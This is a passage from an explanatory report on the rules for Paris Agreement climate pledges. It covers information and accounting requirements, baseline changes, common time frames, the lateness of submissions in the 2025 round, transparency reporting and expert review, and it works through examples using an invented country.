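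The information on planning is the least numerical. Governments describe which institutions prepared the pledge, whether the public, local communities and Indigenous peoples took part, and how the latest global stocktake (the five-yearly review of collective progress) influenced it. Countries with a joint pledge, such as the members of the European Union, also state the terms of their agreement. These requirements are the same for all four forms of pledge. Only countries like Saudi Arabia, which pledge emission cuts as a by-product of adaptation or economic diversification, have to list specific projects here. They also describe how they considered the economic and social effects of climate policies, a concern for countries that depend on oil exports.

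Assumptions and methods make up the longest heading. Every country that counts its emissions names the IPCC methods and conversion factors it uses. Countries that count forests may have three further choices to explain:

- If a wildfire releases 10 Mt, a government may exclude this as a natural disturbance, but it then has to deal consistently with the carbon that the regrowing forest absorbs.
- Timber in a house keeps its carbon for decades, so a government has to decide whether to count the carbon as released when loggers fell the tree or when the wood eventually rots or burns.
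- Where people planted and harvest forests in waves, as in New Zealand, a government may adjust for the effect on net emissions.

For forecasts and other reference figures, the government describes the key parameters, assumptions, definitions, data sources and models. If the description is complete, an outsider can rebuild the forecast and test how slower growth would change it. A complete entry would therefore solve most of the problems with baseline targets that better information can solve. Saudi Arabia left this entry largely empty, and Türkiye postponed it. Some pledges also include pollutants that the IPCC guidelines do not cover, such as soot, and the government explains its own estimates for these.

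The same heading covers any plan to use Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which allows countries to trade emission cuts. If the invented country buys 10 Mt of cuts from a neighbour, it can emit 130 Mt at home and still meet its 120 Mt limit. The neighbour then can't count those cuts towards its own pledge, or both countries would claim the same tonnes. UNFCCC's 2025 synthesis found that 72% of the Parties with new pledges mentioned this kind of trade, so for most of them a domestic emissions figure may not be enough to check the target.

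Under the heading of fairness and ambition, each government explains why it considers its pledge fair and how the pledge goes beyond the previous one. There is no common standard, so a small rich country can point to its tiny share of global emissions, and a large poor one to its low emissions per person. The explanation of progress is most useful when a country changes the form of its pledge, as Nigeria did when it switched from measuring cuts against a forecast to measuring them against a base year. The simplest way to show progress would be to give both pledges in tonnes, using the same inventory, but the list does not require this.

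Under the last heading, governments explain how the pledge contributes to stabilising greenhouse gases and meeting the temperature limits. No single country's emissions determine the temperature, so any answer depends on how much of the global effort the country thinks it owes, which it has already decided for itself under the fairness heading. Most of the pledges in the 2025 synthesis were linked to a long-term goal such as net zero emissions, usually for 2050, so readers can check whether the 2035 target lies on a plausible path to that goal.

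### Accounting for the pledge under annex II

The information list covers what a government promises. The accounting guidance is meant to ensure that the government measures the result on the same basis as the promise.

Countries count emissions with methods and conversion factors that the IPCC has assessed. If those methods cannot measure a pledge, such as a promise to adopt a building code, the country describes its own method. A country should use the same scope, definitions, data sources and assumptions in its accounting as in its pledge. Once it has included a source of emissions or a forest sink, it should continue to include it, and it has to explain any that it excludes. A country that counted its forests while they were absorbing carbon therefore can't drop them without explanation when they start to release it.

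This guidance is meant for changes like China's restatement of its CO2 intensity, which appears to have changed in scope. But the guidance is optional for China's 2030 pledge, because that pledge is an update of its first one.

The wording of annex II also weakens the obligation. Parties "shall" account for their pledges in accordance with the annex, but several of its provisions say only that Parties "strive" to do something or that a change "should" meet a condition. The provision most relevant to inflated forecasts is that Parties "strive to avoid overestimating or underestimating projected emissions", so a government that overestimated by 50% could reply that it had tried not to.

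### What happens when a government raises its forecast

Annex II sets limits on "technical changes" to forecasts and other reference figures. Each should reflect either a change in the country's emissions inventory or an improvement in accuracy that keeps the method consistent. The reason for the change therefore determines whether the invented country's government may raise its forecast from 150 to 165 Mt, which would also raise its limit from 120 to 132 Mt.

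| Reason for the higher forecast | Position under annex II |
|---|---|
| Statisticians find that every past inventory missed a tenth of emissions | Allowed |
| Forecasters correct an arithmetical error in the model | Allowed |
| The finance ministry now expects GDP to grow by 4.7% a year instead of 4% | Unclear |
| The government stops treating an existing efficiency law as business as usual | Not allowed |
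| The government writes the higher forecast into a new pledge | Annex II does not apply |

Correcting the inventory or the model is reasonable. Reclassifying the efficiency law is not, because it breaks the rule on consistent assumptions.

If the economy grows faster than the pledge assumed, both sides have a case. The government can claim that a forecast with current growth figures is more accurate. Critics can answer that it made the pledge assuming 4% growth, and that assumptions are supposed to stay the same. The annex I entry on when a government may update its reference figures could settle the matter. If the pledge allowed GDP updates from the start, nobody has reason to complain, and if it didn't, the critics have the better argument.

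The last row shows the largest gap. Annex II governs consistency between a pledge and its accounting, but not between successive pledges. A government that cannot raise its forecast while carrying out a pledge can submit a new pledge with a higher forecast. Only the treaty's rule of progression limits this, and no institution enforces that rule.

Mexico did this in its 2020 revision. The revision updated a first pledge, so neither annex was compulsory, and even a compulsory annex II would not have stopped it. The revision's effect depended on how much carbon the government expected forests to absorb. If Mexico had fully completed the information list in annex I, it would have stated that assumption, which might have changed the court case that Greenpeace lost for lack of proof.

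Türkiye's 2030 target shows the opposite gap. The government did not change its forecast, so the limits on technical changes never applied. When a forecast turns out to be far too high, the only relevant provision is the one about striving not to overestimate. The rules are therefore better at preventing a government from changing its baseline during a pledge than at getting it to set a reasonable one.

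### How many countries comply

Most governments now supply the information, at least in form. UNFCCC's 2025 synthesis found that 91% of the 64 Parties with new pledges did so. By the end of August 2026, 154 Parties had submitted new pledges, so that figure is based on fewer than half of them. It doesn't cover later pledges such as India's, submitted in April 2026.

The figure also doesn't measure quality. UNFCCC stated it with reference to Article 4 and the looser list of 2015, not item by item against annex I. The same synthesis gives some idea of the difference between mentioning a subject and explaining it. In it, 88% of Parties said the global stocktake had informed their new pledges, but only 80% specified how. So about one in eleven of those that claimed an influence gave no details, although a government can easily explain this in a paragraph without revealing anything sensitive.

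The harder test is whether a reader can reproduce the target. Large emitters whose targets are based on forecasts or GDP ratios do badly on this test, so the omissions are concentrated in the pledges that depend most on their assumptions. Total emissions can therefore remain seriously uncertain even when a high share of countries comply.

A government that leaves out information faces few consequences. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can take up the case of a country that has submitted no pledge, but under its rules, also adopted in Katowice, it does not examine the content of pledges in such cases. Even getting countries to submit a pledge is difficult. Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the committee found that 45 countries had not submitted a new pledge, more than a year after the deadline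 of February 2025. Twelve of them had ignored its repeated attempts to find out why, so it invited them to its next meeting. According to UNFCCC's draft from Antalya, 27 of the 194 Parties had still not submitted a new pledge by 18 November.

### The dispute over "features"

An information list can make a pledge easier to understand, but the government still chooses the pledge's form. Since 2015 the Parties have argued over whether to go further and adopt guidance on the "features" of pledges. Such guidance could recommend or require that pledges contain numbers, or that they be absolute.

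Part of the difficulty is that "features" has no official definition. C2ES notes that people widely understand the word to mean the characteristics of pledges, but that the Paris Agreement does not use it and no decision defines it. Negotiators discussed features in six informal consultations in 2016 without agreeing. In Katowice, they noted that the Agreement already outlines features of pledges and postponed further discussion until 2024.

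The European Union, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and small island states wanted further guidance when the subject came up again in Baku that year. China, India and the Arab Group were among those who opposed it, mainly because they thought it would limit each country's right to write its own pledge. The two sides agreed only to postpone the matter to 2026.

They met again in Antalya in November 2026, where Norway, Canada, New Zealand and the least developed countries also supported new guidance. As Chatterjee reported, supporters argued that warming was now passing 1.5°C, so pledges should describe a path on which temperatures peak and then decline. They said that without changes to the pledges, nobody could properly assess countries' emission cuts.

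The options that C2ES listed before Baku give a better idea of what such guidance could contain. Several would remove problems that annex I only brings to light:

- Separate targets for emissions and for absorption by forests would show how much of a "30% cut" comes from factories and vehicles.
- Clearer rules for conditional targets would tell readers what a country will do without outside support.
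- Common conversion factors would make totals in CO2e consistent from one pledge to another.
- More absolute targets would make it unnecessary to forecast GDP or business-as-usual emissions to find the limit.

The first three would leave governments free to choose how much to cut. The last is more contentious, because a country with an absolute target bears the risk of unexpected growth.

Opponents gave several reasons in Antalya. China, for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, argued that the task was to compile the features already in the treaty and that the talks should not become a lesson in "how to formulate" pledges. It added that pledges concern adaptation, finance and technology as well, and that developed countries had failed to make the cuts of 25–40% by 2020 that the IPCC had once indicated for them. Zimbabwe, for the African Group, said the existing information list was enough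 because countries were using it and had become more transparent. Saudi Arabia, for the Arab Group, also saw no need to go beyond the existing rules. Egypt said that how countries write their pledges is a matter of national sovereignty.

The 91% figure supports Zimbabwe's argument, though it may not be strong evidence. Saudi Arabia is in a weaker position to defend the existing rules, because its own pledge lacks the forecast those rules call for. Egypt's claim that the Katowice decision had already confirmed there was no need for further guidance doesn't match the text, in which the Parties decided to continue considering further guidance.

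Egypt had a stronger argument about temperature. It pointed out that nobody has defined a national pledge "aligned" with 1.5°C, and that doing so would require the Parties to agree on each country's fair share, including its responsibility for past emissions. Changing the format of pledges can't settle that. But the objection applies to only one of the demands made by supporters of new guidance. For example, a government can give a target in tonnes without accepting anyone's view of its fair share.

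Guidance that obliged every country to adopt an absolute target would also go beyond the treaty, because Article 4.4 only recommends such targets, and only to developed countries. Some governments in Antalya cited a 2025 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice held that countries do not have complete freedom over the content of their pledges. China replied that the opinion went far beyond the Paris Agreement. In any case, the opinion sets a standard of care and ambition for pledges and does not prescribe their form.

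The Parties could not even agree on when to end the discussion. The two diplomats who chaired the negotiations proposed continuing at the 2027 conference. Various developing countries wanted to close the subject in Antalya, and developed countries wanted to return to it at the preparatory session in June 2027. The conference closed on 22 November with neither side satisfied, and the item was carried over under what Chatterjee and Kung describe as the rule for unfinished business. Opponents blocked new guidance but could not end the discussion, because that also requires consensus.

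### The review in 2027 and 2028

Under the Katowice decision, the same conference is due to begin reviewing both annexes in 2027, and the Parties aim to adopt any changes in 2028. C2ES warned that this review would overlap with the talks on features. After Antalya the two will run at the same time, so countries that lose an argument in one can raise it again in the other.

The review looks like the better opportunity for anyone who mainly wants to understand pledges. Countries already have a duty to supply information, so the Parties would only need to make it more specific, which would not force any country to adopt an absolute target. They could name GDP in annex I and require a growth assumption with every intensity target. They could require governments with baseline targets to publish the forecast for each year and list the existing policies it includes. They could also require any country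 that changes the reference point or form of its pledge to give the old and new pledges in tonnes, which would close much of the gap in the rules that Mexico used.

Adopting it would still take consensus, and countries that benefit from vague pledges would have a say. If the Parties agree in 2028, governments will have just over a year to apply the changes before their next pledges are due in early 2030.

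## Five-year and ten-year pledge periods

The first pledges differed so much in timing details, such as their start and end dates, that even two absolute targets could be hard to compare. The Katowice list now includes these details.

### Renewal, duration and target years

A "five-year pledge" can mean that a country submits a pledge every five years or that each pledge runs for five years. The treaty requires only that countries submit one every five years. A country could submit a pledge in 2025 for 2031–2035 and another in 2030 for 2036–2040. If its 2025 pledge instead ran from 2031 to 2040, its next submission would still be due in 2030, before that pledge had begun.

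Pledges of the same length can also limit emissions in different years. A pledge for 2031–2035 may limit emissions in 2035 alone, or the total over all five years. The Kyoto Protocol's first round limited total emissions over 2008–2012, so a country had to make up for high emissions in one year with lower emissions in the others. Most Paris pledges set a target for a single year.

According to the World Resources Institute (WRI), the guidance available before the Paris conference asked governments to state their time frames but did not prescribe one. The United States set a target for 2025 and the European Union one for 2030. A 2019 European Parliament text, recorded by Parltrack, noted that many pledges ran for five or ten years, while some ran for less or named no period.

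Suppose two countries each emitted 100 Mt in 2015, and one promised 80 Mt in 2025 while the other promised 70 Mt in 2030. To compare the pledges, an analyst has to estimate the second country's 2025 emissions by interpolating between its 2015 emissions and its 2030 target. A straight line gives 80 Mt, which makes the pledges look equally strict. But the second country never promised to follow a straight line, and could still be emitting 100 Mt in 2025, so the two countries' combined emissions that year could be 160 Mt or 180 Mt. A total for 2030 also requires a guess, because the first country has promised nothing for that year. The total would be 140 Mt if it kept cutting at the same pace and 150 Mt if it stopped in 2025, and global totals depend on the same kind of guess.

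### What a single-year target leaves open

Even with a shared end year, countries could follow different emissions paths to their targets, and a second target halfway would only partly help. Suppose a country emits 100 Mt a year and pledges to emit 80 Mt a year ten years from now. All four of these paths meet the target.

| Path | Emissions in year 5 | Emissions in year 10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
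| Emissions fall by 2 Mt every year | 90 Mt | 80 Mt | 890 Mt |
| They stay at 100 Mt for nine years, then drop | 100 Mt | 80 Mt | 980 Mt |
| They drop to 90 Mt in year 5, stay there, then drop again | 90 Mt | 80 Mt | 930 Mt |
| They drop to 90 Mt in year 5 only, return to 100 Mt, then drop | 90 Mt | 80 Mt | 970 Mt |

The late drop adds 90 Mt compared with the steady decline, which is more than a full year of emissions at the promised level. Few countries could cut a fifth of their emissions in one year, so real delays would add less than 90 Mt.

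The last two rows show what happens if the country also promises 90 Mt in year 5. If it makes that cut permanent, the possible excess falls from 90 Mt to 40 Mt. But if emissions are low only in year 5, the extra target achieves very little. Shorter pledge periods therefore reduce the possible excess, but only a limit on total emissions removes it.

Emissions can also be low in the target year by luck. In 2009 the United States promised to cut its emissions to about 17% below the 2005 level by 2020. Its emissions were roughly 13% below that level in 2019 and more than 20% below it in 2020 because of the pandemic, then rebounded.

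Limits on total emissions over a period produce smaller headline percentages than single-year targets, which may help explain why they are rare. New Zealand's 50% cut by 2030 becomes 41% when officials express it as a budget for 2021–2030, because the budget includes the early years, when emissions are still high.

Single-year targets also complicate the trade in emission cuts under Article 6. In Climate Home News' *'Common timeframes'*, an explainer on the dispute over pledge periods, one interviewee said the length of pledges would affect how governments assess each trading period. Suppose the country above emits 90 Mt in year 10 and buys 10 Mt of cuts from a neighbour in that year alone. It would seem to have met its 80 Mt target, although it bought nothing in the other nine years. The trading rules adopted in 2021 address this by letting a country either set out a path or budget for the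 whole period and account for its trades every year, or count only its average yearly purchases. Under the averaging method, the country could count 1 Mt in year 10 and would miss its target by 9 Mt.

### From mixed periods to a common end date

Governments knew in 2015 that the mixture of periods was a problem. Article 4.10 of the Paris Agreement required the CMA to consider common time frames at its first session. That session opened in Marrakech a year later, and according to Oxford Climate Policy's *Common Time Frames*, the CMA passed the matter to one of the UNFCCC's permanent negotiating bodies.

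Much of the mix of five-year and ten-year periods disappeared before the negotiators reached a decision. In Paris, governments had also agreed that countries with a 2025 target should submit a new pledge by 2020, while those with a 2030 target could resubmit or update the one they had. Most of the new pledges, including the United States', were for 2030. The negotiators still had to settle the period after 2030.

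At Katowice, negotiators disagreed about when common periods should start and how long they should last. Major emerging economies proposed a start date of 2041, according to BusinessGreen's *Global alignment of climate plans pushed to 2041 in UN draft* (2018). Another proposal, described in Down To Earth's *Time is running out and negotiators are still not happy*, was for each country to submit two consecutive five-year pledges at once, which would have given ten years of certainty while keeping a separate target for each half. In the end, decision 6/CMA.1 required Parties to "apply common time frames" to pledges implemented from 2031 onward, but didn't set their length.

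After the next conference, in Madrid in 2019, ten options remained. The United Kingdom, which hosted the Glasgow conference in 2021, made pledge periods one of its top three priorities for completing the Paris rules. Ministers from Switzerland and Rwanda led the talks there. *A Time Frame For Ambition* (2021), by the environmental coalition Climate Action Network, reported that the ministers cut nine options to two: a common period matching the treaty's five-year cycle, or no change.

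Two days later, when countries seemed about to choose five-year periods, a new draft would have let them skip the 2025 submission. Climate Action Network's *Uncommon time frames* (2021) objected that this appeared to violate the treaty's requirement to submit a pledge every five years. It instead proposed a single sentence under which each Party "shall communicate" in 2025 a pledge ending in 2035, in 2030 a pledge ending in 2040, and so on.

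The final text has the same dates but a much weaker verb. Decision 6/CMA.3, as drafted in UNFCCC's *Common time frames for nationally determined contributions* (2021), reaffirms that pledges are nationally determined and "encourages" Parties to use those end dates. The Parties had made common time frames compulsory at Katowice, before deciding what they would be, but only recommended the dates they chose at Glasgow.

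The Glasgow decision also names no start date, so it is not strictly a rule about five-year pledges. A country can describe its 2035 pledge as running from 2026 or from 2031. The choice does not affect a target for 2035 alone, but it changes a budget for total emissions over the period. If emissions fell evenly from 100 Mt in 2025 to 80 Mt in 2035, a budget matching that path would be 890 Mt starting from 2026 and 420 Mt starting from 2031. Readers would need to know which period a budget covers before comparing it with another country's.

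### The arguments for five years and for ten

Climate Home News reported before the Glasgow conference that the countries most vulnerable to climate change wanted five-year pledge periods, while Russia and Japan wanted ten-year periods. By the time the conference took place, supporters of five years included the European Union, small island states, the least developed countries, the African Group and a group of Latin American countries, according to Climate Action Network. At the conference, the United States and China announced that they intended to submit pledges for 2035 in 2025, which made a common end date much more likely regardless of what the decision required.

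The choice matters because of how pledges fit with the global stocktake, which comes two years before each new round.

| Stocktake | Pledges due | With five-year periods | With ten-year periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2025 | New target for 2031–2035 | New target for 2031–2040 |
| 2028 | 2030 | New target for 2036–2040 | Chance to revise the 2031–2040 target |
| 2033 | 2035 | New target for 2041–2045 | New target for 2041–2050 |

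Supporters of five-year periods worried most about "lock-in". With ten-year periods, a weak target set in 2025 could stand until 2040, even if the 2028 stocktake showed that countries were doing far too little, or if clean technology became much cheaper. Oxford Climate Policy adds that a longer period encourages governments to delay action until near its end.

Supporters of ten-year periods could answer that no pledge is ever locked, because Article 4.11 lets a Party strengthen its pledge at any time. Japan and Australia provide evidence for both views. In 2020 each resubmitted the 2030 target it had announced in 2015. Japan then raised its target in 2021, and Australia did so in 2022 after a change of government. Both countries were therefore able to do more partway through a long period, but the five-yearly renewal in 2020 didn't prompt them to, since each already had a target with ten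 years left to run.

The case for ten years rested mainly on planning. A company deciding whether to build a power station wants to know the rules decades ahead, and a ministry needs time to pass laws and see them work. These are good reasons to announce targets early, but they don't require long pledge periods. A country that announces its 2035 target in 2025 gives companies ten years' notice, even if the pledge formally covers only 2031–2035. It can also add a provisional target for 2040 or put a longer-term target into domestic law. The European Parliament text backed five years on the understanding that countries would remain free to make long-term commitments like these.

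Ten-year periods would save small administrations only a modest amount of work, because the treaty would still require a submission every five years. The saving would be larger if governments simply resubmitted their old pledges, as supporters of five-year periods feared they would.

Some governments wanted no common period, arguing that each country should decide how long its pledge runs. The Glasgow text accommodated this objection. It is a fairly weak argument about sovereignty, because a shared end date doesn't affect how much a country promises to cut or in what form. WRI's *Can Countries Put National Climate Plans on a Common Time Frame?* argued that global progress is easier to assess when countries carry out and report on their pledges over the same period. Most of that benefit comes from the shared date, so ten-year periods would have provided it too. The advantage of five-year periods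 is that each stocktake leads to a new target.

### What happened in the 2025 round

Most countries followed the Glasgow recommendation, which the Parties repeated in 2023. By late March 2026, more than 130 countries had submitted new pledges, and the IEA found that "the vast majority" had set targets for 2035. The UN Development Programme found that 75% of new pledges had economy-wide targets for that year. The share of pledges ending in 2035 is at least that high, since a pledge can also end that year without an economy-wide target. China, India, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Türkiye all set targets for 2035, although in different forms.

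Saudi Arabia is an exception because its new pledge is for 2040. Anyone comparing it with other large emitters in 2035 has to interpolate, and also guess the forecast behind the pledge. A straight line from its promised cut of 278 Mt in 2030 to 335 Mt in 2040 gives about 307 Mt in 2035, but the government has not promised that figure.

Governments were much worse at submitting on time. Pledges are due at least nine to twelve months before the relevant conference. The 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, opened on 10 November, so the deadline was 10 February. Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, counted 13 submissions by then. The countries that missed the deadline produced 83% of global emissions.

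LSE's *Turning promises into progress* (2025) reported that the UNFCCC secretariat then extended the deadline to September. This seems to have been a practical concession rather than a rule change. In 2026 the compliance committee still told late countries that they were more than a year overdue, according to UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement* (2026).

Many pledges arrived around the Belém conference. UNDP counted 53 Parties that submitted pledges in November 2025 alone, and reported that more than 50 others had postponed their submissions to 2026 for political and operational reasons. The European Union's joint pledge accounts for 28 of the 53 Parties, so there were far fewer separate pledges than Parties. Later counts come from the compliance committee, in UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) and UNFCCC's *PAICC17 Meeting Report* (2026), and from the unadopted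 draft at Antalya.

| Date | Parties with a new pledge | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 13 | Dunne |
| 25 June 2025 | 24 | LSE |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | UNFCCC |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | UNDP |
| 27 March 2026 | 139 | UNFCCC |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 | UNFCCC |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | UNFCCC |

C2ES (2026) credits the compliance committee with much of the improvement. The committee contacted 171 Parties about their pledges in 2025 and followed up with reminders and private meetings. This outreach may well have helped, especially in small countries short of staff. But the timing of the submissions suggests that many governments were working towards the Belém conference, where a missing pledge would have been embarrassing.

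The delay partly defeated the purpose of the deadline, which was to give governments time to read each other's pledges before they met. The UN's synthesis for Belém covered only about 30% of global emissions. A country that submitted in November 2026 also has only a little over three years before its next pledge is due.

Countries that are late with a new pledge have generally still had one in force, since most of their old pledges run to 2030. The compliance committee counts a Party as having "maintained" a pledge only if the pledge's time frame still applies. In March 2026 it found one Party that failed this test, but by July every Party passed, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). Some committee members also think that a "successive" pledge must in principle end later than the one before it (UNFCCC, 2025), which would mean that a country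 could not meet its duty by submitting another target for 2030. A country whose pledge ends in 2030 will have none in force from January 2031 unless it submits another.

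## Tracking progress with indicators each country chooses

While a pledge is in force, the government must report on it every two years. The rules for these biennial transparency reports are in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), which the Parties adopted at Katowice as decision 18/CMA.1.

Pledges take so many forms that the Parties did not prescribe a single measure of progress. Each country chooses its own indicator, which may be a number or a description, and gives its value at the starting point. In every report, the country adds the latest values and compares them with the starting value. In the first report with data for the pledge's final year, it states whether it met the target.

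That statement can come late. The first reports were due on 31 December 2024 and contained data up to 2022. With the same two-year lag, reports due at the end of 2036 will contain data only up to 2034, so many governments won't have to say whether they met a 2035 target until the next reports are due at the end of 2038.

The least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion. Other developing countries can apply looser versions of some rules if they lack the capacity for the full ones, but they have to say which rules these are and explain what capacity they lack.

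### Filling in the structured summary

Governments enter most of this information in a "structured summary", a set of four tables in decision 5/CMA.3 (UNFCCC, 2021). The first three tables cover the indicator, the definitions and the methods. The fourth has a column for each year.

Suppose the invented country's pledge runs from 2026 to 2035, and it fills in the summary at the end of 2030 with data up to 2028. The table below shows its entries for the intensity pledge and the entries it would have made if it had instead promised to close its five oldest coal plants and adopt a building code.

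| Entry | Intensity pledge | Policy-only pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Emissions per unit of GDP | Number of listed plants closed; legal status of the code |
| Starting value | 1.00 Mt per unit in 2020 | No plants closed; no code |
| Updates to the starting value | A new figure if statisticians revise the 2020 inventory | None |
| Relation to the pledge | The indicator is the quantity in the target | The indicators are the promised actions |
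| Definitions | Which GDP series, in which year's prices | What counts as "closed"; which buildings the code covers |
| Methods | IPCC inventory methods and the source for GDP | The government's own way of tracking its policies |
| Yearly values | 0.89 in 2026, 0.87 in 2027, 0.85 in 2028 | One plant closed in 2026, a second in 2028; code adopted in 2027 |
| Target | 0.67 in 2035 | Five plants closed and the code in force by 2035 |
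| Total emissions covered by the pledge | 116 Mt in 2028 | Not applicable |
| Forests, if the emissions total omits them | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Traded emission cuts | None so far | None so far |
| Progress | 15% below the starting value | Two of five plants closed; code adopted |
| Was the pledge met? | Blank until there are data for 2035 | Blank until there are data for 2035 |

The definitions can matter as much as the numbers. If a power company stops running a coal plant but keeps it ready to restart, the government has to decide whether to count that plant as closed. A country with an intensity pledge can also use the entries on definitions and data sources to add details the pledge left out. India, for example, could name the GDP series that its 2035 pledge doesn't specify.

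Updating the starting value can change the result. If statisticians raised the invented country's 2020 emissions from 100 to 105 Mt and left 2028 alone, the reported improvement would grow from 15% to 19%. The rules limit this by requiring countries to recalculate the whole series, so that a new method alone doesn't create a trend. Correcting a real error in one year's data would still change the comparison, as it should.

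The total emissions row applies only where a pledge covers emissions. With the policy-only pledge, the government could omit the row, and a reader of the summary would see two closed plants and a new code. The 116 Mt would still appear in the national inventory, a separate part of the report.

A government's choice of start date also affects what it has to report. If the invented country had described its pledge as running from 2031, the first yearly value would be for 2031 and, with a two-year lag, would not be due until the end of 2034, when the target would be one year away.

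### Progress against a country's own promise

The invented country's GDP grew by 4% a year and was 37% higher in 2028 than in 2020. Its emissions per unit of GDP were 15% lower, so its emissions were 1.37 × 0.85 = 1.16 times the 2020 level, an increase of about 16%. To see how far it has come towards its target, an analyst can divide the improvement so far by the improvement promised:

(1.00 − 0.85) ÷ (1.00 − 0.67) = about 45%

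The government can therefore truthfully report that it has made nearly half of the promised improvement while its emissions have risen by a sixth. It is also somewhat behind schedule, because eight of the 15 years from 2020 to 2035 have passed. Its intensity fell by 2% a year up to 2028 and would have to fall by about 3.4% a year after that to meet the target. The rules require neither calculation, only a comparison with the starting value, which here is "15% lower".

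Suppose a second country promised to cut its emissions by 20% from 100 Mt and has so far cut them by 9%. It has also made 45% of its promised improvement, although its emissions have fallen by 9% while the first country's have risen by 16%. Each percentage measures a country's progress against its own promise, and neither shows which promise was harder to keep. China and India have reported this kind of progress on their intensity targets.

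Governments generally have to publish projections of their emissions, but the rules don't let anyone use these to assess progress under the treaty unless the projection is itself the baseline for the target. Even if the invented country projected that its intensity would be only 25% below the 2020 level in 2035, its official record for 2028 would not change.

### Counting a traded cut once

When one country sells an emission cut to another, the rules require a "corresponding adjustment" so that they don't both claim it. The seller adds the traded tonnes to its emissions, and the buyer subtracts them.

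Suppose the invented country emits 130 Mt in 2035 and buys 10 Mt of cuts from a neighbour that emits 50 Mt.

| | Actual emissions | Adjustment | Figure that counts towards the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented country (buyer) | 130 Mt | −10 Mt | 120 Mt |
| Neighbour (seller) | 50 Mt | +10 Mt | 60 Mt |
| Both | 180 Mt | 0 | 180 Mt |

The adjusted figures add up to what the two countries actually emitted. If the neighbour skipped its adjustment, the total would be 170 Mt, and 10 Mt of emissions would go uncounted. If the neighbour had promised to stay below 55 Mt, selling would also make it miss its pledge, because the adjustment would raise its figure above that limit.

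For an intensity pledge, the buyer makes the adjustment before dividing by GDP. The invented country's unadjusted 130 Mt would be 0.72 Mt per unit of GDP, which misses the target, while the adjusted 120 Mt is 0.67 and meets it. Countries may also trade in other units, such as megawatt-hours of clean power, and the summary has a row for an indicator adjusted in that unit. A policy-only pledge is harder to adjust because a policy such as a building code has no emissions total to which a seller could add 10 Mt. The tables let the seller identify the categories of emissions concerned and report tonnes for those.

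Countries have hardly tested these rules. In the first round of reports, only two Parties recorded any transfers, although most new pledges mention trading.

### Results from the first reports

UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025) covers the 101 reports that Parties had submitted by 15 April 2025, three and a half months after the deadline. Developing countries accounted for most of the delay. *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) found that all 90 Parties yet to submit in late February were outside the group of industrialised and former Soviet-bloc countries that had targets under Kyoto. UNFCCC's Antalya draft counts 140 reports, which still leaves 54 Parties without one. Some of these are least developed countries or small islands with no fixed deadline.

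The 2025 synthesis assessed progress from the reports of 79 Parties, counting the European Union once. Together they chose 248 indicators, but 60 Parties chose only one, usually a measure of total emissions. The other 19 chose between two and 37 each, including indicators such as wind and solar capacity, forest area and the share of non-fossil energy.

The UNFCCC's secretariat, the permanent staff who serve the negotiations, found initial progress in 50 Parties, which produced 58.6% of global emissions in 2020.

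| Type of target | Parties | Progress | More effort needed, or mixed results | Impossible to assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28 | 19 | 0 | 9 |
| Cut from a base year | 23 | 15 | 7 | 1 |
| Several targets of different kinds | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Fixed level of emissions | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensity | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-year budget | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Carbon neutrality | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
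| Policies or co-benefits | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 79 | 50 | 18 | 11 |

"Progress" means different things in different rows. A country with a baseline target passed if its emissions were below the business-as-usual forecast for that year, and all 19 that the secretariat could assess passed. An inflated forecast makes this test easy to pass. A country that pledged a cut from a base year had to move closer to its target, and 15 of 22 did. Countries with emissions budgets faced the strictest test, because they could have used no more than a proportional share of the budget by that date. Two of the three narrowly failed.

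The 50 Parties are therefore those whose chosen indicator passed the test for their type of target. The count can't show that countries with baseline or intensity targets are doing better than those with base-year targets, although the table might give that impression. Countries that track more targets are also more likely to find one going wrong, as eight of the 12 with several targets did.

The evidence was limited in any case. Most pledge periods began in 2021, so the reports contained at most two years of results, and some Parties gave only one. Both years were unusual because of the pandemic and the recovery from it. Emissions excluding forests rose by 4% from 2020 to 2021 among the 105 Parties with inventory data for both years. The second round of reports, due on 31 December 2026, should extend the record to 2024.

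The secretariat also found basic faults in the reporting. Of the 79 Parties, 20 left out the table of yearly values or submitted it blank, so staff had to search the text for the figures. The secretariat could not assess eleven Parties because the indicator or its starting point was missing or inconsistent. Nine of these had baseline targets, so nearly a third of the countries with such targets had not supplied enough information to compare their emissions with their own forecast. Only 30 Parties gave a projection for 2030.

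Lack of capacity explains part of this. According to the UNFCCC's web summary, *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports*, 47 of the 66 developing countries used at least one of the looser rules. Their reasons included a shortage of national data and unclear arrangements for sharing data between ministries. Many also asked for help with tools for tracking their pledges. But a baseline target already contains a forecast, and a government that produced one for its pledge should be able to copy it into a table.

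### What reviewers may check

After a country reports, a team of experts reviews its report. Governments nominate most of the experts, who serve as individuals, and each team has one lead reviewer from a developed country and one from a developing country. The team sends questions, spends a week on the review and drafts its own report, which the country can comment on before publication. If the country has not fully met a rule that says "shall", the team makes a "recommendation", and for weaker rules it offers an "encouragement".

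Reviews got going slowly. EnviroNews Nigeria counted 50 in 2024 and 2025 combined, and the total had reached 112 by November 2026.

Reviewers check whether a report follows the rules and consider how the country is carrying out its pledge. They may not make political judgments, and they may not review whether any of the following is adequate:

- the pledge itself, or the country's description of it
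- the indicators the country chose
- its domestic policies
- the financial support it gives to other countries

They also have to accept a developing country's own decision that it needs the looser rules.

Reviewers could point out that the invented country had not named its GDP series, or ask why it changed its method between reports. They could not call a one-third cut in intensity too weak, or object that total emissions would be a more useful indicator. A country that will easily exceed its target under existing policies can therefore complete the review without any criticism of the target.

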